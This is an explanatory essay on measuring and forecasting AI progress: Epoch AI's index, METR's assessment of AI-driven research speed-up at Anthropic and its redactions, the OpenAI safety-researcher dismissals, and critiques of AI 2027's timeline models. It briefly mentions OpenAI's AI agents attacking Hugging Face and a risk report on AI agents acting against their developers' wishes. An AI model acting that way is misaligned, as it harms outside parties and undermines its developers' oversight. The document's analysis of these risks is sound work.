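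A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the recorded scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, provided the tests overlap. Suppose model A took only an old benchmark, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0, the formula gives these results:

| | Ability | Old benchmark (difficulty 0) | New benchmark (difficulty 2) |
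|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | 27% | 5% (predicted) |
| Model B | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | 3 | 95% (predicted) | 73% |

Model B's scores on the two benchmarks show that the new one is two units harder. C can therefore be placed four units above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

Measurements of speed depend heavily on the slope. If the three models came out a year apart, ability rose by two units each year, which is a steady pace. But if the new benchmark has a slope of 0.5, the same scores put C four units above B, and the pace seems to have doubled. The program can estimate slopes only if several models have been tested on both benchmarks, and the result still depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis's doubts about taking distances literally therefore apply to this index too.

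Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. It gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about a third as wide as the gap between the other two models, so a trend is reliable only if it is based on many models.

### An earlier acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure it tried eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process.

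Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves predicted the data about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

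WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models were released, so it might have missed a change.

Epoch AI warned that the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and programs can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

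Epoch AI estimated that growth in the best ECI scores sped up by 90% in April 2024. METR's comparison for Anthropic starts in March 2024. If both analyses are right, Anthropic's recent acceleration was in addition to the one that reasoning models brought.

### Eleven weeks at the company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring the effect requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic let METR look for that evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

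As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR statement calling its access "unprecedented". That access even covered the company's forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but didn't test the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to. METR measures time horizons by running its own tasks, but at Anthropic it analysed scores the company had recorded, so any error in those scores would carry over into its estimate.

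Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, can include unreleased models. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI gives more weight to coding and multi-step agent tasks than Epoch AI's index does. If so, Epoch AI's warning about programming applies even more strongly to the AECI.

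### Almost no acceleration, or nearly a tripling

METR's main analysis found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a year of recent work brought about as much progress as 23 months had before. Summaries by Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, show how much the answer varies with the method:

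| Analysis | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, for much the same reason that changing the slope altered the speed in the three-model example. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken 13 months at the bottom of the range and nearly three years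 at the top.

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, which is a reason to distrust the 1.9 figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which is a reason to distrust the comparison with other companies.

METR also had to decide whether Anthropic's pace had changed lastingly or one big improvement had raised it temporarily. Suppose a company normally gains 16 index points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 10. That year's gain is 26 points, or 1.6 times the usual pace, but the next year's will be back to 16. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still explain the gain this way, with Claude Mythos as the exception. The newer internal models make this explanation less likely because they continue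 the faster trend. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

According to Brinsa, a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have exaggerated the change. News reports simplified the comparison. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months.

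METR's time horizons suggest a smaller change, if any. November's doubling time of about 110 days implies progress 1.2 times as fast as January's estimate for models since 2023 (131 days), but slower than January's estimate for models since 2024 (89 days). These figures cover every company's public models and come from different sets of tasks, so they can't refute an estimate about Anthropic, but they make the lower half of METR's range harder to dismiss.

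Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. They based this on the index and other evidence, some of which METR could not publish. The published figures alone support only the weaker conclusion that Anthropic has probably sped up, by an amount that could be small or very large.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

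A company can speed up progress by hiring more people or buying more chips, so faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this very uncertain.

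If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added 80 percentage points of the old pace. Without AI, the company would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, AI's contribution falls to 24 points, and if it is 3 times, the contribution rises to 160. AI's contribution is therefore uncertain because both the total speed-up and the 80% figure are uncertain.

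In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff gave different explanations for the pace of progress and did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. METR found that AI was mainly helping people do research and could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, according to Globaia's summary. But researchers described "signs of life".

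Anthropic's staff also estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its 2025 trial is a good reason for caution, because programmers in it thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Even if the estimate were accurate, models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power.

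Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how large the benefit to researchers would have to be to double overall progress. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having taken part in the project or seen the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows as before, doubling the total from two units to four would require better methods to contribute three, so methods would have to improve three times as fast.

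Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to

√(researchers' effective labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so Cotra arrives at a range of four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. That is close to the 12 from the polls, but Cotra's result depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. If computing power mattered more, researchers would need a much larger boost.

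Anthropic itself had used a much higher conversion rate. It reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, but argued that doubling progress would take about ten times the benefit it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that the model helped as much as if every employee had worked four times as fast. Because there is so little agreement on how to convert productivity into progress, the match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 only weakly supports METR's estimate.

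### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the project allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a conclusion depended heavily on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not.

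METR reports that Anthropic justified the redactions by saying rival companies could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason given for the redactions is believable, because details of how a leading company trains its models are valuable to rivals. Publishing them could also speed up the whole industry, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked in a September essay to slow down. Commercial interest and safety both favour the same redactions, so readers can't tell from them which mattered more to the company.

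The missing material affects some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can examine the index analysis and dispute its assumptions, but they can't do this with the 80% share for AI because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR also reported finding no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be its most alarming finding, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

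METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain. Some readers, however, assume that the redacted evidence must be stronger than what METR published, and Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying this. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was less redacted. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report examined the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. METR could probably discuss this risk without describing how the companies make better models, but a company would want to keep the causes of faster progress from its rivals.

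METR's need for access and its concern about AI risk could bias it in opposite directions, and there is little sign that it exaggerated here. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress would accelerate greatly before AI could do research without people. Six months later, METR reported that something like this was probably happening.

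### A threshold at twice the old pace

The difference between 1.8 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs.

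In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this position to investors. Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

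Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it would be unfair to call it false. But it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to a reader who wanted to know whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Anthropic publicly took the lower side of an uncertain estimate, which suited the company, just as it suited OpenAI to put the higher of two true scores at the top of its GPT-6 Astra announcement.

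A company in Anthropic's position has reasons to want its progress judged either fast or slow. According to Chan and Huamani, in November it was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors would like to hear that its models are improving quickly and help to build their successors. Fast progress also strengthens Amodei's case for an industry-wide slowdown. But a company that admits crossing a safety threshold can expect demands for stronger precautions, and may have to delay products or spend more on safety while its rivals carry on.

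There is no evidence that either interest determined the wording in August. Anthropic also published figures that made it look faster. According to Mowshowitz, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. In its filing for the share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings, so Anthropic had a strong reason to mention the possibility. The warning was still weaker than METR's conclusion about models Anthropic already had in July.

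METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because models can cross an early warning threshold before the danger becomes serious.

Cotra goes further than METR and believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading of a twofold speed-up that comes mostly from AI, but METR's figures aren't enough to confirm it. METR compared the recent pace with an average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Suppose Anthropic averaged 16 index points a year before October 2025, managed 20 in its best sustained stretch, and has since reached 31. Its recent pace would then be 1.9 times its earlier average but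 only 1.55 times its earlier best. It is also unclear whether the second condition is met. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. A strict reader could count that as below the threshold, while a lenient one could say that AI plausibly explains the doubling.

A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold can resolve each of these ambiguities however it prefers. Anthropic could reduce the problem by stating in advance which index, starting period and share for AI it will use, and by publishing the range of its estimate along with the verdict.

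Anthropic has shown outsiders more of this evidence than it had to. It gave METR the private report, which is how the public learned that the two versions differed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three in September (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

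It would be better for several organisations to review the hidden evidence, because a second team could check METR's reading of it without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals. But the public would still depend on people who had agreed to Anthropic's terms. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which would let people Anthropic hadn't chosen see the evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

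An evaluator working inside a company also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents in July, and METR published its findings in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that a week later the three released an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

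Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

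OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't publish what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent staff an internal memo about the matter.

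The two accounts conflict on whether the researchers mishandled information, but parts of both could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages and the policies. Korbak's account of what he was told also comes from one side of a private conversation.

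The letter warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. If so, the dismissals harm outside evaluation no matter who was at fault. At Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had redacted its evidence, so readers knew that something was missing. When an employee decides not to mention a problem in an interview, the evaluator may never find out, in which case it can't warn readers. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect those who follow them, and would make it easier for a company to show that somebody had broken them.

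## AI 2027 and forecasting by extending measured trends

Five days after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project used it to bring its own dates forward. The group now expects an AI that could replace human AI researchers in 2027. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues supported the scenario with a computer model that extends the trend in METR's time horizon.

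### From a trend to a date

To forecast an event from a measured trend, a forecaster picks a quantity, fits a growth curve to its past values and decides what level of the quantity represents the event. The forecast is the date when the curve reaches that level.

Suppose we want to forecast when AI will be able to do a month of skilled software work, which we define as a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, roughly a working month. METR's latest figure for public models is 27 hours, so the horizon would have to grow 6.2 times, or double 2.6 times. At METR's recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in about nine months, in late summer 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would take about 18 months, until spring 2028.

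| Horizon that stands for the event | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

METR can measure how fast the horizon has grown, but no experiment has shown how long the horizon must be before a company could replace its engineers. Forecasters have to guess, and the guess can move the date by years. They also have to choose which curve to extend, and Jonas Moss found that four reasonable ones fit METR's data about equally well. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, responds to the charge that the group relies too heavily on straight lines by calling a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

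### The model behind the scenario

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI agent that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could also run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing budget.

AI 2027's simpler forecasting method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the target horizon on METR's tasks at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work, measured against the best people. He multiplied that by 20 because METR's tasks are easier than real work and METR timed less expert people.

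Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that doublings would slow down. One argument for the shrinking doublings was that people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one day to two. The choice between the first two curves matters a great deal, as a calculation from the model's central values shows:

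| Target for the 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The full simulation then adds a few months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. It also includes feedback, in which better models speed up AI research and so bring the next models sooner.

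The second method accounts more explicitly for the gap between benchmarks and real work. It estimates when models will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, six for working without ready-made tests, three for large codebases and about seven for cost and speed. Smaller items and an allowance for the unforeseen bring the total to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, making their own estimates using the same method, allowed about 75 months.

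Lifland's median dates from the two methods were 2027 and 2028. But Lifland's overall forecast, which also considered factors outside the model, was 2030, and FutureSearch's was 2033. The scenario was therefore faster than its own forecasters expected. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half of its probability on later years.

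### A curve that always reaches infinity

The best-known criticism came from a blogger and computational physicist. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation behind the shrinking doublings, which the forecast had described only in words. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for all of them is

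4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Each doubling on the curve takes less time than the last, and an infinite number of them fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches every possible target by about the end of 2028, wherever it starts. If models in 2025 had managed only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, they would have been 36 doublings further back, but the curve would reach a ten-year horizon only eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be 13 years.

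A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved from the published 2027 to 2035. The data did affect the median, presumably because about half of the simulated futures used other curves. titotal's criticism is therefore strongest against the most likely year, which gave the scenario its name.

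titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this particular one and found little. Many curves would fit a recent speed-up. Long tasks might also be harder for models to learn than Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, because there are fewer examples of them to train on. And the original model treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers in it mattered more.

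Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published. He disagreed with titotal on method but agreed to drop one argument for the shrinking doublings. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's objections but says some of them require too close a match to past data. Lifland had revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which moved the two medians to 2029 and 2030, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

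In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed another mistake, a bug in the feedback calculation. In their example, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The bug had moved the median forecast about nine months earlier. The group had also publicised a graph with an incorrect curve that rose faster than the model's typical path.

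The bug, the graph and the dropped argument all made progress look faster. That could be chance, but people also tend to check a result less carefully when it agrees with what they already believe. The forecasters published their code, which let titotal examine it, and disclosed the bug even though it weakened their case.

### Marking the scenario against 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. They calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 100% meant that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would happen after about 37 months.

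The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical path in the April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the wrongly drawn curve.

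AI's effect on researchers' productivity was far behind AI 2027's forecast, mainly because the authors had concluded from METR's 2025 trial that their estimate for the starting point was too high. In a blog comment, the AI Futures Project argued that the grade was "arguably" too harsh, since productivity had risen during the year, but from a lower base.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a more flattering mean of 75% and median of 84%. Suppose eight benchmark predictions are at 90% of the predicted pace, one revenue prediction is at 110% and one productivity prediction is at 20%. The average over the ten predictions is 85%, but the average over the three categories is 73%, because the productivity result counts for a third of the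 total instead of a tenth. I think averaging by category is better here, since eight similar benchmarks are not eight separate pieces of evidence.

In July the authors raised the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. For this update the authors removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it also removed the SWE-bench prediction that had missed. An outside grader using rules fixed in advance would have been more convincing.

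### Dates that moved both ways

The forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, both later than before. Both then shortened their forecasts by about a year and a half. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The two now thought that METR's horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them in practical use.

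By August the group was less confident in forecasts based on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in this approach, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group gave more weight to uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work when they use AI.

Kokotajlo's version of the new calculation uses only three numbers. Uplift is 2 today, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the calculation puts the automated coder in May 2028.

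The uplift target is easier to interpret than a time horizon of ten years, but the starting value is much harder to measure. METR's second trial suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives 33 months from a starting value of 1.2 and 13 months from 4. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date, but according to a footnote, the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

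### A forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 are a simpler test of trend extrapolation, because they concern the horizon itself. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the recent faster growth continued.

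Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the January forecast and far below the correction. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the forecasts. Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks that were long enough. A single estimate as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 was weak grounds for multiplying a forecast by four, although Cotra also relied on agents having written large programs such as a compiler.

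### What a forecast inherits from its measure

Some flaws in the time horizon have little effect on forecasts. If METR's human times are all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the starting point shifts by 1.2 doublings, or only about four months at the recent rate. Unrepresentative tasks are a much bigger problem. OpenAI's records of its own research imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours that doubles every five months. On that trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month after 6.2 doublings, in spring 2029 instead of late summer 2027.

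Horizons may be much longer on some other tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days. A forecaster can therefore start from two hours, 27 hours or several years for roughly the same generation of models. The right starting point depends on which kind of work the forecast event requires, and the trend can't be used to determine that.

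### The November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replaced the coder milestone with a superhuman AI researcher. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. On 10 November, they all judged that AI would probably reach it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

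The biggest reason for the update was METR's work at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, reports that the rise in Anthropic's index went from about 15 points a year to about 29. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is what METR's factor of 1.9 gives if AI accounts for 80% of the increase. That would put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even under the group's most aggressive forecast in August, this had less than a 4% chance.

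| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the main model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up by now | February 2027 |

The last method discards at least 96% of the simulated futures because they don't match the measurement. With so large a mismatch, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3.

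Lifland and colleagues make their central claim conditional on METR being right. They also warn that they published in a hurry, that the modelling may contain errors, and that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The public evidence isn't enough to establish whether METR is right, because the reasons for its 80% figure are redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt how forecasters were using them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

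Tadepalli also tests the claimed productivity gains by asking what else they would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would trade 40% of headcount for the best agents, which by the same reasoning implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. A survey at another company can't disprove the Anthropic figure, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

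Even a correct estimate for AI research would be weak evidence about the rest of white-collar work. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slower progress often think the bottleneck will be collecting data in other fields, and METR didn't study that. The forecast for a superhuman researcher therefore has better support than the 35% to 65% estimate for automating every office job.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when the AI companies described their own progress.

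### Why vivid and early dates spread

Within weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website, and its authors had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. titotal suspects it spread because it combined a gripping story with serious-looking research. The simulation's median dates and wide error ranges alone would surely have attracted fewer readers. Similarly, in November 2026 the military news site Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline emphasizing the early end of a forecast, that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year".

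Early dates also suit the group's politics. Lifland and colleagues used the November update to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is more urgent if the danger is a year away. But they moved their dates later during 2025, even though this weakened their message. Vivid forecasts are also more exposed to criticism. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that claims about the future are often too vague, and they named months and numbers that critics could check.

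Cautious forecasters are rewarded differently. They sound sober, and it takes longer to prove them wrong. FutureSearch's April 2026 update described parts of the scenario as "scarily close" to reality, yet moved its own date for the superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. The small change may be good judgement, since a story's resemblance to the news is weak evidence of when a particular technology will arrive, but nobody will be able to check the forecast for years.

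The AI Futures Project's latest dates should be much easier to check, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. The forecast is conditional on nobody doing so. If companies or governments agree to the pause the group is asking for, the lack of a superhuman researcher at the start of 2028 would not mean the forecast had failed.

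## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and company leaders, scored against outcomes

The AI Futures Project publishes its calculations and grades its own predictions. Most other AI forecasts are only survey answers or interview remarks, which someone else has to check later. Two checks published seven weeks apart in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI had progressed faster than almost everyone expected. A website that tracks famous predictions had settled five of them, and four had failed because the forecasters had expected too much too soon.

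### How forecasters report and score probabilities

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Surveys like this usually report the median answer. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the evidence that superforecasters' accuracy lasts comes from several years of geopolitical questions, so it doesn't prove that they are good at forecasting AI.

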